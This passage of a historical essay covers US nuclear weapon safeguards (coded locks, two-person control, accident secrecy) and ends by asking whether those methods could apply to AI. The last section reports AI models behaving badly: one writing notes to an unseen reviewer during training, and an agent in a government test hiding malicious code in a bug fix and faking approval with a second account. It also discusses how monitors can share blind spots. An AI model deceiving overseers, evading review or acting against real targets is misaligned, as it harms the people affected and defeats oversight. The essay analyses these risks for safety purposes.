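| The same, with the British systems | $10.2 million | December 1963 |
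| Also weapons of American forces committed to NATO, except those based in Britain | $15.2 million | March 1964 |
| Also American weapons in Britain and on carriers in European waters | $23.4 million | August 1964 |

Kennedy chose the fifth option. The committee had complained about allies, and the third option would have addressed that complaint for less than half the money. The fifth also put locks on weapons that only Americans handled, which makes sense only if Kennedy took Wiesner's first and third aims seriously for American troops too.

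The program moved quickly. President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a March 1963 order that gave it the highest national priority. But certain older bombs could not easily take the new switch and got mechanical combination locks as a stopgap. Wiesner also had no specific hardware to propose for the Davy Crockett, a very small missile that troops might carry close to the front.

### What the lock does

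A permissive action link (PAL) keeps a weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. Crews can store, move and load the weapon without the code, so it can stay on alert while a distant headquarters decides whether to authorize its use.

The first type of lock, Category A, was for missiles, and crews had to unlock it on the ground before launch. Category B worked with a controller in the cockpit. Both used a single four-digit code. The later Category D accepted several six-digit codes, so a headquarters could release some weapons and keep others locked. Sandia also worked on tamper-resistant systems. It had finished the development projects by late 1965, then set the technology aside until a customer wanted it.

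A PAL and a safety switch both hold a circuit open, but they have to close it at different times. Stevens explains that a safety switch should close as late as possible, after the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target. A PAL should be unlocked soon after a valid order arrives, or the order may not be carried out. A bomber taking off to attack would therefore carry unlocked bombs, which would still have to survive a crash at the end of the runway without a nuclear explosion.

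Sandia therefore insisted on separate hardware for the two jobs and gave them to separate groups of engineers. After the Palomares accident, a Livermore proposal could have blurred the distinction between the two jobs, so Sandia's Jack Howard wrote to the physicist Edward Teller, who chaired the committee considering it, to urge caution. Separate hardware takes more space and money, but a single part that did both jobs would have to compromise on when to close, and one defect could remove both protections.

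The designers had not been told how good a lock had to be, because nobody had defined the threat. Sandia responded by assigning people to attack its own designs. It also lent a prototype to the National Security Agency, whose codebreakers spent about two weeks on it without finding the code. An engineer in the same Sandia division as the inventor later found it. Stevens, who elsewhere insists on independent assessors, concedes that this case suggests deep knowledge of the technology may matter more than independence.

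### Two people

The two-person rule forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or carrying out a critical step alone. It came out of the Air Force safety studies that began in 1957, in which SAC officers took part. Sandia Corporation's 1961 report lists the rule among procedures already in use, along with requiring more than one person to authenticate an order, although the National Security Archive credits the report with recommending the rule.

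SAC also applied two-person control to its bombers. Carl Carlson's review of weapon safety had found that a crew member could arm a bomb with only two simple switch operations. Sandia redesigned the control panel and proposed another switch elsewhere in the cockpit for a second crew member to operate. The armed services at first declined to pay for the new panel, but SAC's aircraft received it in 1958 and the second switch, nicknamed the War-Peace Switch, in 1959. In Minuteman launch centers, two officers had to turn keys at the same time in switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

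A single-seat fighter has no second crew member to satisfy the two-person rule. Sandia's 1961 report suggested that a coded lock might restore the rule's intent, since the pilot would need a code from someone else.

Personnel screening is meant to keep unstable people away from weapons. Stevens partly credits Iklé's 1958 study for the formal screening program, which covered people in critical positions. Sandia also wanted to limit what those people could learn. In its 1961 report, Sandia complained that there were more than 800 copies of a maintenance manual with complete circuit diagrams for one type of bomb, though the government planned to build only 100 of the bombs.

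The two-person rule is good at stopping one person who acts alone, provided that the other is paying attention and willing to object, but it is less good at stopping collusion. Suppose that one officer in 1,000 would launch without orders. If officers are paired at random and neither influences the other, both will be willing in only one crew in a million. But if a willing officer could persuade or threaten one partner in 100, about one crew in 50,000 would be dangerous, 20 times as many. These numbers are invented to illustrate how heavily the rule depends on the two people being independent, and soldiers who live and train together and differ in rank are not very independent.

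The officers who rigged their missiles at Malmstrom in 1962 acted together. The unstable pilot Sagan describes turned on both arming switches himself, so having two switches did not always require two people to operate them.

A sane, loyal crew can also make a mistake. Sandia worried in 1961 that a unit might act on faulty local intelligence or mistake a nearby nuclear accident for the start of a war. Two-person control may not prevent this, because two people who see the same misleading evidence may well agree. Screening won't remove them either, because they are sane and loyal. A PAL helps because a mistaken crew without the code can't arm the weapon.

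None of these measures restrains a president. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading scholar of nuclear command, called for major changes to constrain a president who wanted to use nuclear weapons first without apparent cause (*Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, 2018). Such an order would be valid and the codes would go out as intended, so this would not be unauthorized use in the sense used here.

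### Why the armed forces resisted

The Joint Chiefs had insisted in 1958 that part of the bomber force stand fully armed at all times. With a lock, a weapon would not work until one more message got through, and that message might never arrive. In a review of Schlosser's book, Blair (2014) describes secret studies that found a small number of Soviet weapons could kill the country's leaders and destroy their means of sending launch orders. If the codes were lost with the leaders, the weapons would be useless. The same fear helps explain why presidents gave senior commanders conditional authority in advance to use nuclear weapons.

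Sandia shared the commanders' worry. Its 1961 report argued for coded switches but also warned that central control could give an enemy or a saboteur a way to disable a significant part of the arsenal.

Wiesner answered that the code could be held at any level of command. In an emergency, headquarters could give it to the American custodian on the spot, and the weapon would be as ready as one without a lock. This answered the readiness objection well but weakened his third aim, because commanders would be most tempted to release codes early when tension was high, which was also when unauthorized use was most likely.

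Pride was also a factor. Sandia named the device the "prescribed action link," but the armed services insisted on "permissive," a change Stevens considers a subtle but critical sign of the quarrel between civilians and soldiers. Some officers resented what they saw as civilian hardware that could endanger their missions. Sandia had already caused offense by calling its flight-sensing switches "goofproofers," and an Air Force officer bluntly told a Sandia manager that the service had no "goof-off" personnel.

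Critics of the locks had some evidence. The batteries and chargers that came with the first PALs proved unreliable, and Sandia had to send engineers to Europe to help fix problems with the equipment and procedures. Stevens thinks the engineers' presence reduced some of the resentment, though he still met it years later.

For weapons on ships, the Navy instead relied on a removable part that the local commander held until the decision to fire. Even this was too slow for submarine missiles, where Stevens says the loss of readiness would have been "intolerable," so the Polaris submarines went to sea without PALs. They relied mostly on procedures that required several crew members to act together. These may have been adequate against one disturbed sailor, but they were much weaker against a crew that had agreed, rightly or wrongly, that it should fire.

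### The Minuteman code

There was also a dispute over locks on land-based missiles. In August 1963 the Pentagon was delaying any decision on locks for the Minuteman until it had a feasibility report, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). The missile later got a coded unlocking system, and the force grew to 1,000 missiles under McNamara.

In January 2004 Blair asked McNamara what he had believed about those locks in the 1960s, and McNamara answered confidently. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) described the locks as missing in practice. Blair (2015) restated his claim that until 1977 launch crews had to set the unlocking panel to eight zeros before they turned their keys. The missiles would not accept a launch command without this code, so the lock worked, but every crew knew the code and could unlock the missiles.

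The Air Force denied this in a document prepared for Congress, stating that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman missile.

The National Park Service records that Blair served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974, including as a launch officer in charge of ten Minuteman missiles, with backup responsibility for 40 more. He was therefore in a position to know about the early 1970s, but not about the 1960s or the years just before 1977. The Air Force had better records, but also an obvious interest in the answer. Its denial is also narrower than it sounds. No crew ever launched an armed Minuteman in war, so the denial could be literally true of wartime launches even if the panels were set to zero for years.

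Blair's account is more convincing than the official denial because it is specific, he did the job himself, and it fits SAC's known priorities. But it is still one man's testimony, and only the crews' checklists or the code records could settle the question. If he is right, McNamara's locks gave no protection, and preventing an unauthorized launch depended on two officers with two keys, screening, and whatever else restrained the crews. This would not necessarily mean that an unauthorized launch was likely. But SAC would have disabled a safeguard it did not want while leaving the locks in place, and a civilian inspector who checked only that they were installed would have found nothing wrong.

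### Polaris and Pershing

Since 1960, the safety studies of each weapon system had been supposed to cover deliberate unauthorized launch, but Stevens writes that reviewers tended to treat this as the Defense Department's responsibility. If a missile had a PAL, its warhead could not explode even if someone launched the missile without authorization. For bombers and ballistic missiles without PALs, a defense agency or contractor analyzed the danger and presented the results to the safety group for judgment.

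That judgment mattered most for missiles like the Polaris A-3, which carried three warheads and had no PAL, so an unauthorized launch could have ended in nuclear explosions. The main remaining physical barrier was the metal shields around the missile's launch circuits. Richard Shay of the AEC objected that they were too weak, and he ended up alone in objecting. The Navy eventually had to fix the problem, and in 1974 Shay's office gave him a raise for this and other safety work.

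The Pershing II, an Army missile for Europe, did have a PAL, and the weak point was a proposed training procedure. In exercises with an earlier Pershing, crew errors during the countdown had caused many of the failures in simulated launches. The Army wanted crews to practice on missiles that were standing alert, with real warheads and working igniters, and to carry the countdown to one second before launch. Crews would go through every human action needed for a launch, using simulated codes, and only the PAL would stay locked.

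Stevens had assumed that somebody would drop the plan because it was so absurd, but nobody did. As technical adviser to the safety review planned for March 1983, he drafted a statement that the exercise left too little protection against both an unauthorized launch and a nuclear detonation. The committee rejected it five to two, with only the Energy Department and the Defense Nuclear Agency's field command supporting him. His statement went into the record as a minority opinion.

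But the missile had another barrier, a device in its first-stage motor that prevented ignition until it received a coded signal. Stevens credits this to Captain John Hogan, an Army officer on the project who had borrowed Sandia's strong-link technology and had also pressed the contractor to study unauthorized launch before the review. The National Security Archive treats the device as the solution to the problem Stevens raised, though it calls the officer Wagner. Stevens does not say that the Army gave up the exercise. It seems that the device made a risky procedure tolerable and that the Army never accepted the objection to the procedure.

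### Devices or procedure

No one is known to have detonated or launched an American nuclear weapon without authority. This is true of the weapons in Europe, which had PALs from the early 1960s, but also of the Polaris submarines and the bombers and missiles of the 1950s, which had none. The record therefore can't show that locks made the difference. It is somewhat better evidence that procedures helped, because all these forces used them. But most soldiers don't want to start a nuclear war, and that would have kept the record fairly clean even under much looser rules.

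The stronger argument for PALs is that they could guard against threats that procedures could do little to stop. Two-person control and screening already gave fair protection against a lone disturbed individual, as Wiesner recognized, but little against an allied unit that decided to seize its American bombs or an isolated crew that sincerely believed war had begun. In both cases the people on the spot agree with each other, so the only useful check is to withhold something they need. A PAL does this as long as its code is held elsewhere.

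Procedures probably prevented more trouble day to day, while locks guarded against rarer and larger dangers. Each was weak where the other was neglected. A PAL can't stop a crew from using a weapon without authorization if every crew knows the code, and the procedures on Polaris depended on a metal shield that nobody had tested properly.

Both civilians and soldiers deserve credit for these safeguards. Congress and the weapons laboratories got the locks into Europe despite military reluctance, much as the civilian account of nuclear safety would predict. But the two-person rule came from Air Force officers, Iklé worked for an Air Force think tank, and an Army captain put the coded device in the Pershing. The armed forces were fairly inventive about restraining individuals, and mainly resisted safeguards that would restrain commanders by making their weapons depend on a message from someone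 else. Because there was no war in Europe, it is unknown how long headquarters would have withheld the codes during one.

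## Who was told about the accidents and the risks

Presidents decided how many weapons were on alert and how far to trust the officers who held them. In 1958 the Strategic Air Command (SAC) was planning routine flights with sealed-pit weapons, and Eisenhower depended on his officials to tell him how dangerous the flights would be.

### What Eisenhower heard

Eisenhower and General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had reassured the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, about the safety of American weapons. According to the National Security Archive, neither Eisenhower nor Twining knew that sealed-pit weapons were entering the stockpile. Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission soon pointed out that their assurances did not cover these weapons, and that scattered plutonium might require evacuations.

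In March 1958 the Joint Chiefs wrote that safety controls, including four separate mechanisms needed to detonate a weapon, had made the risk of an inadvertent explosion a "negligible factor." On 29 August a briefing officer told Eisenhower that, with proper safety controls, the probability was extremely remote and "approaches zero."

The officer may not have been lying. Six months later, Carlson's figure for a spontaneous detonation was also close to zero. But that figure excluded crashes, fires and human error, and the phrase "with proper safety controls" excluded much the same things. Four mechanisms can also give less protection than expected, since one crash at Goldsboro defeated three of the four safety devices that Parker Jones counted.

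Eisenhower would have learned more from hearing that the AEC was still working on its answer to the Pentagon's 1957 question about how to make the weapons safer.

Later presidents received an annual report on nuclear safety. The weapons laboratories were contributing to it by 1976, but officials in the late 1980s resisted mentioning the W69 warhead in it. Stevens distrusted soothing phrases about risk, such as "virtually impossible." He wrote that they may produce "warm feelings," but that the public has to realize that the risks cannot be zero and that nobody can ever really know them. Donnell records that in 1977 Sandia's president, Morgan Sparks, said the laboratory wanted a "vanishingly small risk," another phrase on Stevens's list.

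### What the services told the designers

Carlson had to collect his accident data from armed services that the National Security Archive calls recalcitrant, though Colonel John Dishuck, who chaired the Air Force's safety study group, helped him analyze earlier accidents. Carlson also found that Sandia's engineers had no channel for learning about future accidents, and he recommended that the Pentagon create one covering every accident and incident.

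Stevens credits Carlson's work with helping to create a joint accident coordinating center at Sandia Base in 1958, with one branch for the Pentagon and one for the AEC. From 1959 the services reported about 130 accidents and incidents a year. Many were minor, such as a warhead that fell four feet from a truck to the pavement. In a more alarming case, lightning struck a cargo plane carrying nine warheads, and observers saw a ball of fire pass through the plane from nose to tail.

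Rivalry, fear of blame and the lack of anyone whose job was to pass on the information are likely reasons these reports were slow to start. Military secrecy can't explain the delay, because Sandia's engineers had security clearances and had designed much of the hardware.

An accident on 5 December 1964 showed why the designers needed to know about accidents quickly. At a Minuteman missile silo near Vale, South Dakota, someone repeatedly removed and reinserted a fuse while checking the security system, which set off a small rocket on the missile. The blast knocked the nose section, with its 1.2-megaton warhead, 75 feet to the silo floor. According to the National Security Archive, the Air Force asked Sandia and Livermore for help but was ready to lift the warhead out before their experts arrived. A Livermore official advised it to wait. The engineers worried that static electricity could cause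 a detonation, so the recovery team electrically isolated the warhead from the crane and raised it in a nylon cargo net.

Sandia's report said that a careless recovery might have put the weapon "in a more critical state." Six years after the coordinating center opened, the report recommended that the laboratories respond to future accidents "whether requested or not."

### Palomares

On 17 January 1966, a B-52 on airborne alert collided with its refueling tanker above the Spanish coastal village of Palomares, killing seven airmen. *From Nuclear Weapons to Global Security* (Olmstead and Johnson, 2024) describes what happened to the B-52's four hydrogen bombs. One came down under its parachute with little damage. Two hit the ground at about 325 and 225 feet per second, and their conventional explosive detonated, scattering plutonium over several hundred acres. The fourth fell into the Mediterranean,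 and the Navy took months to recover it.

The Spanish government asked the Americans not to discuss the nuclear side of the accident, so Air Force press officers resorted to telling journalists that searchers had not yet found "the thing that is not a bomb." Madueño Álvarez (2026), in *España en el mapa durante la Guerra Fría*, links Spain's secrecy to its isolation. Spain was outside NATO and had few partners besides the United States, and Franco's government did not want the public to know that American bombers were flying over other countries with nuclear weapons.

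An American official at the search site thought the silence was foolish. In an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training, he recalls telling the admiral there that the admiral had nothing classified at the site "other than that bomb down there." The admiral still wanted to avoid the press. Communist stations were broadcasting anti-American material to the villagers, and many people elsewhere got their idea of the search from *Thunderball*, the James Bond film then in cinemas.

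Transcend's *Decades Later, Sickness among Airmen after a Hydrogen Bomb Accident* (2016), a reprinted newspaper report, describes how the Department of Veterans Affairs kept rejecting claims from airmen who had cleaned up plutonium at Palomares, because the Air Force had recorded that the accident harmed nobody. The Air Force was responsible for the accident and also kept the records used to decide the claims. Some of the about 500 other veterans who cleaned up after the Thule crash sued in 1995 and lost, because federal law protects the military from negligence claims by troops. All the named plaintiffs have since died of cancer. This does not prove that plutonium caused the cancers, and the Air Force says a later reassessment found no reason to expect acute effects. Air Force Medicine's *Palomares*, an official web page, now offers exposure reports for both accidents.

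In the 1980s the State Department commissioned an internal history of the Palomares and Thule accidents to learn from them. The official who wrote the foreword thought the harm to national security from another accident would depend largely on how well the two governments involved managed the emergency. This was useful advice for an embassy, but it did not address whether the flights had been worth the risk. The department released most of the study only after an appeal, and the National Security Archive's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013) made it public.

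### Denmark

Denmark did not want nuclear weapons on its soil, which included Greenland. In November 1957 the American ambassador asked Prime Minister H. C. Hansen whether he wished to know before the United States stored any there. Hansen replied in writing five days later that he saw no need to comment, since the Americans had shown him no concrete plan and had not asked for his government's view. According to the State Department's *Informal Record of Remarks*, he called the paper personal and highly secret, allowed one copy for each side, and insisted that there be no publicity "now or later." The United States took his answer as permission. In January 1968, neither the State Department nor the embassy could find the American copy.

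Officials had considered the chance of an accident four years before the Thule crash. After a B-52 with two nuclear weapons crashed in Maryland in January 1964, the American ambassador and the Danish under secretary for Greenland discussed what would happen if another one crashed near Thule. The ambassador suggested that Denmark could then tell the press that American activities in Greenland served the defense of the free world and had full Danish cooperation. The under secretary did not object, and did not pursue the matter.

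The day after that crash, the Pentagon acknowledged that the bomber had carried nuclear weapons. According to the State Department, Danish ministers announced that no such aircraft could fly over Greenland. Officials of both countries insisted that the bomber had come near only because of an emergency, according to Nukestrat's *Denmark's Thulegate*, by the nuclear weapons researcher Hans Kristensen. In fact, it had been circling the base to watch the warning radar. The State Department's *Intelligence Note* from that month says the Danish government accepted the American explanation.

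Denmark then asked for an absolute ban on storage and flights. *Briefing Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs (Leddy)* lists avoiding public discussion of nuclear movements among the American aims. The two governments settled on a secret exchange of notes. In a State Department draft (1968), the United States promised to keep nuclear weapons out of Greenland and its airspace "except as a result of a joint decision." American negotiators warned that in a sudden crisis there might be no time to consult. The Danish foreign ministry's public statement of 31 May, which the State Department reproduces, mentioned no exceptions.

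| When | What Danes heard | What officials knew or later found |
|---|---|---|
| January 1968 | Nuclear-armed aircraft may not fly over Greenland | They had done so almost daily since 1961 |
| May 1968 | No storage and no flights | Both remained possible by joint decision, and flights in an emergency without consultation |
| Mid-1995 | Bombers had flown over, but no weapons had been on the ground | Thule had stored bombs in 1958 and antiaircraft warheads from 1959 to 1965 |

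Foreign Minister Niels Helveg Petersen gave the 1995 assurance just after meeting the American secretary of defense. A few days later he received a letter that corrected him and listed four bombs, 15 non-nuclear bomb components and 48 air defense weapons. Denmark published the information despite the letter's warning, quoted in Nukestrat's *U.S. Letter to the Danish Government*, that if it came out, Washington would "neither confirm nor deny its validity."

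American policy everywhere was to neither confirm nor deny the presence of nuclear weapons. This made sense because if officials denied that a ship carried weapons whenever it had none, an enemy or a thief could infer from their silence about another ship that it carried them. Officials could make an exception after an accident, as they did at Thule, but at Damascus in 1980 they would not tell even the vice president whether a nuclear weapon was present.

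The policy was also convenient for allies. When an American aircraft carrier visited Copenhagen, its admiral told reporters that he could neither confirm nor deny that it carried nuclear weapons. Nukestrat describes how the Danish government chose to ignore its own ban on such weapons during these visits while telling the public that everyone was respecting it. American secrecy made this possible, but it is hard to put all the blame on the Pentagon, because it was mainly Danish voters who were kept uninformed, and their own leaders wanted that.

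### The public version of Goldsboro

Americans could read about Goldsboro in the official list of 32 accidents. According to the summary, as Donnell quotes it, the wing failed and two weapons separated from the aircraft. One bomb's parachute opened and it suffered little damage, the other fell free and broke apart, and "no explosion occurred."

All of this is accurate, but the summary omits the arming sequence and the single switch that stopped it, both of which Sandia's engineers had described in February 1961. An engineer who knew the Mark 39 might have recognized the open parachute as a sign that the bomb had started to arm itself, but most readers would have found it reassuring.

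The introduction to the list is misleading in a similar way. The Department of Defense wrote that newer designs had improved, redundant safety features to ensure that an accident would not cause a nuclear explosion. This described the newest weapons reasonably well, but most of the stockpile was older, and Sandia had already told the Pentagon that four types needed urgent attention.

### What came out later

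Schlosser obtained Jones's 1969 memo through a freedom-of-information request, and *The Guardian* published it in 2013. That month, in a post collected in Arms Control Wonk's *Broken arrows and near misses*, Michael Krepon wrote that as far as he could tell the press coverage contained nothing new. He had a point, because Ralph Lapp had described the accident in a 1962 book. But readers then could not tell whether Lapp was exaggerating, whereas the memo came from Sandia's own safety supervisor.

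In 2014 the National Security Archive published Carlson's 1959 study, Brodie's 1987 history and a heavily cut version of one Sandia report on Goldsboro. In 2021 the Energy Department gave Government Attic, a website that requests and posts official records, a much fuller version of that report, along with Bickelman's report and the report on the 1964 Minuteman accident.

Stevens meant his history to circulate widely among weapons specialists at the lowest level of restriction, "Official Use Only." Reviewers found it too detailed for that, so he wrote a shorter version for wide use and put the rest, including the outcomes of some contentious episodes, in a classified one. The Energy Department then raised the classification of the shorter version to secret as well. The National Security Archive, which requested it in March 2014 and published it in November 2022, doubts that all the deleted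 passages are truly sensitive. For example, much of the section on Goldsboro is missing, although the department had released detailed charts of both bombs' arming sequences the year before. Some of these cuts may be justified, but outsiders cannot check.

Secrecy could also make an accident look worse than it was. In 2001 a BBC journalist received 348 American documents on the Thule crash, and in 2008 the BBC suggested that one of the four bombs might never have been destroyed. The Danish foreign minister asked for an inquiry, and Christensen (2009) concluded that no bomb was missing. Searchers had failed to find one piece, a uranium rod from a bomb's second stage, about the size of a marshal's baton. The American government had reason to keep quiet about such a part, but its silence allowed people to suspect that a whole hydrogen bomb was missing.

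The National Security Archive published two more collections in 2025, after the Trump administration's talk of acquiring Greenland revived interest in the subject. *The United States and Greenland, Part I* (2025) covers the decisions behind the secret deployments, and *The United States and Greenland* (2025) covers the Thule crash and the political crisis it caused in Denmark. Both appeared 57 years after the crash and are mostly about diplomacy.

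### Which secrets were worth keeping

We can judge a secret by who could have used it to do harm. A circuit diagram could help a saboteur, and a weapon's location could help a thief. POPCORN is a harder case. Los Alamos used this name for the possibility that one weapon going off by accident could set off others beside it, on a bomber or in a storage building. The laboratory studied this in 1960 and wrote in 1975 that "there may be a problem." The public had some right to know that, but the information could also have helped someone planning an attack on a storage site.

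An enemy probably could not have used the news that a switch had prevented a nuclear explosion in North Carolina, at least after the Air Force had modified the remaining bombs. News of the 1957 conversation with Hansen would probably also have been useless to an enemy after a few decades.

Besides protecting security and avoiding embarrassment, officials had another motive for secrecy, which was to keep public alarm from reducing readiness. Carlson had warned in a 1959 study that the reaction to an accidental nuclear detonation could bring a "disastrous curtailment" of readiness. Military planners who tried to work out acceptable accident rates similarly worried that people, who accept natural disasters as tragic but unavoidable, would blame a nuclear one on "irresponsible" soldiers and scientists. Someone who believed that bombers on alert were preventing a war could see public alarm as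 a danger in itself.

Carlson was arguing for safer weapons, not for secrecy, but his fear also gives an honest official a reason to hide accidents. Under that reasoning, the public's judgment is a hazard to manage. Palomares and Thule, the two accidents that nobody could hide, were a partial test of that fear. They helped to end airborne alert in 1968, as did its cost and the growing number of missiles that could do the bombers' job. Ending the alert reduced readiness without disastrous results, and it probably did more to prevent accidents than any switch installed that year.

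### How civil aviation does it

American civil aviation handles the same kind of information differently. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, publishes its findings on airline accidents. Pilots and controllers can report near misses to a confidential system that NASA has run since 1976. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons, and the regulator generally does not punish an unintentional violation that someone reports promptly.

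The nuclear forces did nearly the opposite. They kept the findings secret and disciplined people by name, including David Powell after he dropped the socket at Damascus.

Military control does not require such secrecy, since the Air Force can evidently admit its crews' mistakes within a year when no nuclear weapon is involved. In June 2026 it published an investigation into a tanker that had made an emergency landing the previous July with a damaged refueling boom. The investigation mainly blamed the boom operator's incorrect control inputs (Stassis, 2026, *KC-46A boom mishap caused by operator and F-22 pilot errors, investigation finds*).

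But the comparison doesn't show that openness would have made nuclear weapons safer. Airlines make millions of flights a year, so investigators can find patterns that they couldn't find in a few dozen bomber crashes, and an airline that frightens its passengers loses money. Weapon designers working in secret could still learn much of what investigators learn from near misses in aviation, provided the reports reached them, as many did after 1959. But a closed system lacks an audience that can insist on a repair, and the W69 stayed on alert until Congress and the press took up the matter.

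### The 2007 flight

In August 2007, crews mistakenly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles to Louisiana, where the missiles sat unguarded for hours. Someone told *Military Times*, which published the story within a week, whereas a Cold War commander might have expected to keep such an incident quiet.

The National Security Archive notes that the incident eventually led to a major shake-up of the Air Force's leadership. In June 2008 the secretary of defense forced out its civilian head and its top general, after a further inquiry into missile parts sent to Taiwan by mistake. After Damascus, by contrast, the general who had made the main decisions apparently kept his job, so disclosure had at least changed who was held responsible for a mistake.

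It is less clear whether this changed how people handled the weapons. A fire burned unnoticed in a Wyoming missile silo in 2008, and in 2014 antinuclear activists easily got through the perimeter of Volkel, a Dutch air base with a NATO nuclear depot. These were different failures at different places, so they are weak evidence either way. The public learned about the 2007 flight from a leak, which is an unreliable way to find out about near misses. Outsiders could see the generals leave, but it remains secret whether Sandia and the other laboratories still update their studies of particular weapons.

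## Whether nuclear safety methods could work on AI

By 2012 American warheads seemed safe enough that specialists at a workshop on the subject worried more about cost, command and cyber security. Weaver quotes one as saying that safety "is not something I lose sleep over." People worried about artificial intelligence (AI) have since looked for methods to borrow. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear record, most of them about strategy, treaties or regulation. Whether the engineering would also transfer is a narrower question, and the answer depends on the method.

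Whether nuclear safety methods could work on AI also depends on the danger. Someone might steal an AI model or misuse one to build a weapon. People might also lose control of a system, meaning they can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop it. A safeguard against one of these dangers can be useless against another, just as a fireproof switch doesn't protect against a disloyal crew.

### Inert weapons and trained systems

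Developers train an AI model by adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until its output scores well, rather than writing its behavior line by line. The weights hold everything the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model.

A warhead does not act on its own, and stray current in a burning bomber does not adapt to get around a safety switch. Engineers can list the few conditions that would make a warhead dangerous and use physics to predict how its parts will behave in a fire.

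A trained model is harder to predict. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that one of its Claude models had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" during training, even on tasks that didn't mention one. The company discarded three days of training to remove this behavior.

A model can also work against a safeguard. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran one hacking exercise 122 times with the usual safeguards off and internet access deliberately on. Models acted against real targets in ten runs, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is. In the worst case, an AI agent hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix, submitted it to a software project, and used a second account to fake approval of the change.

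Warheads were unpredictable too until Sandia started burning circuit boards, and Weaver points out that most engineers of the 1950s and 1960s also believed their designs were safe. But they could learn how the materials behaved by experiment, because a second board of the same material chars much like the first. A new AI model may behave quite differently from the last one, and it may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also had to argue that its model could not undermine the company's own assessment of it, which no warhead designer ever had to do.

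### A number to meet

Walske's limits of one in a million and one in a billion were useful partly because they settled what people were counting. Weaver describes two earlier military studies that show the confusion. One recommended a maximum chance of one in 100,000 per year for an accidental hydrogen bomb explosion. The other gave one in ten million over the lifetime of a weapon in storage. For weapons loaded on aircraft, its figure for a hydrogen bomb was one in five per decade.

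It isn't obvious what a safety limit for AI should count. A limit of one in a million is strict for something that happens once a year, like a bomber crash, but very loose for something that happens all day. Contractors who give feedback on Anthropic's models had about 133 million exchanges with them in eleven months. If a developer promised that no more than one exchange in a million would go dangerously wrong, the promise would allow about 133 failures in those exchanges alone.

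AI systems are easier to test repeatedly than warheads. About 3,000 tests without a failure would support a claimed failure rate of at most one in a thousand. That many tests would use up a lot of warhead parts, but developers already run some AI evaluations many thousands of times. However, the result holds only for conditions like those in the test. The choice of test cases has no effect on when an accidental fire breaks out, but a model with a reason to misbehave might do so only in a case that nobody tried.

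Sandia reached one in a million by multiplying the failure rates of independent layers, and Weaver warns that independence gets harder to achieve as a system grows more complex. Anthropic uses Claude models to monitor other Claude models, and the monitors may well share the blind spots of the models they check. If two monitors each missed one bad action in a thousand, but the second missed a tenth of what got past the first, together they would miss one in 10,000, compared with one in a million if their failures were independent.

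Anthropic rates its risks in words. In August 2026 it raised its rating for misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their makers did not intend, from "very low" to "low," mainly because of the British test. It said its own arguments probably still supported "very low." The caution was sensible, but outsiders cannot easily check a standard that depends on such a judgment. The company was also less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in what its models could do, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

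Some papers in Hatz's review call for "affirmative safety," a principle from nuclear regulation under which a developer must show that certain risks stay below a threshold set in advance. This looks feasible for a narrow event, such as a model leaving its test environment. For loss of control as a whole, I expect the figures would be no more reliable than the one-in-a-hundred-billion estimates that Stevens distrusted.

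### A part that fails first

A weak link protects a warhead by failing early in a fire, which leaves the weapon unable to detonate. Nobody yet knows how to build a similar part into a trained model. Engineers can only build one into the surrounding equipment, for instance by making the model stop whenever its monitoring stops.

By contrast, Anthropic's models kept working while a safeguard was off. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons were off on the platforms its feedback contractors used. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught, so nobody saw a warning. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company retroactively raised its February rating for the risk from "very low" to "low." A later search of the surviving transcripts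 found no worrying misuse.

The closest AI equivalent to a melting point, a physical property that a safety device can rely on, may be the size of a model's weights. In May 2025 Anthropic described limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its models' weights. It has not published the actual limits, but if a model's weights took up two terabytes and no more than one megabyte a second could get out, copying them would take about 23 days. The limit works whether the copier is a thief, an employee or the model itself, so it guards against theft and one route to loss of control. It helps less against someone who trains a cheaper model on the original's answers. Anthropic thinks roughly 10,000 transcripts could be enough to make trying that worthwhile.

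### A coded lock

A permissive action link (PAL) suits a weapon that its owners hope never to use, because headquarters can withhold the code for decades without losing anything. An AI model has to run all day to be useful, so a lock on the whole model would be open nearly all the time. Locking only the dangerous abilities would be more practical.

Anthropic already sells something like this. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 has wider filters, while Mythos 5 is available only by invitation. This guards against misuse by customers but not against theft. A warhead's lock is stolen along with the warhead, whereas the filters sit outside the weights, and Anthropic acknowledges that anyone who obtained the weights could run the model without the filters.

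A lock might instead be built into the specialized chips that run large models. Hatz describes a proposal to govern AI through chips, because they are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, but adds that chips are harder to detect than uranium and that released model weights have no real nuclear parallel. Once other people have copies of the weights on their own machines, no headquarters can withhold the unlock code.

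In one respect, PALs are still a better precedent for AI than the safety switches. Their designers expected an intelligent opponent and paid people to attack the locks. An AI model that looks for ways around a barrier is much more like that opponent than like the fires the switches were designed to withstand.

### A second person

Two-party authorization is the closest parallel to a nuclear safety method, though AI developers took it from general security practice. Anthropic listed it among its protections in May 2025. According to the company's February 2026 report, a second employee must approve requests for access to model weights. Anthropic still listed the measure in August.

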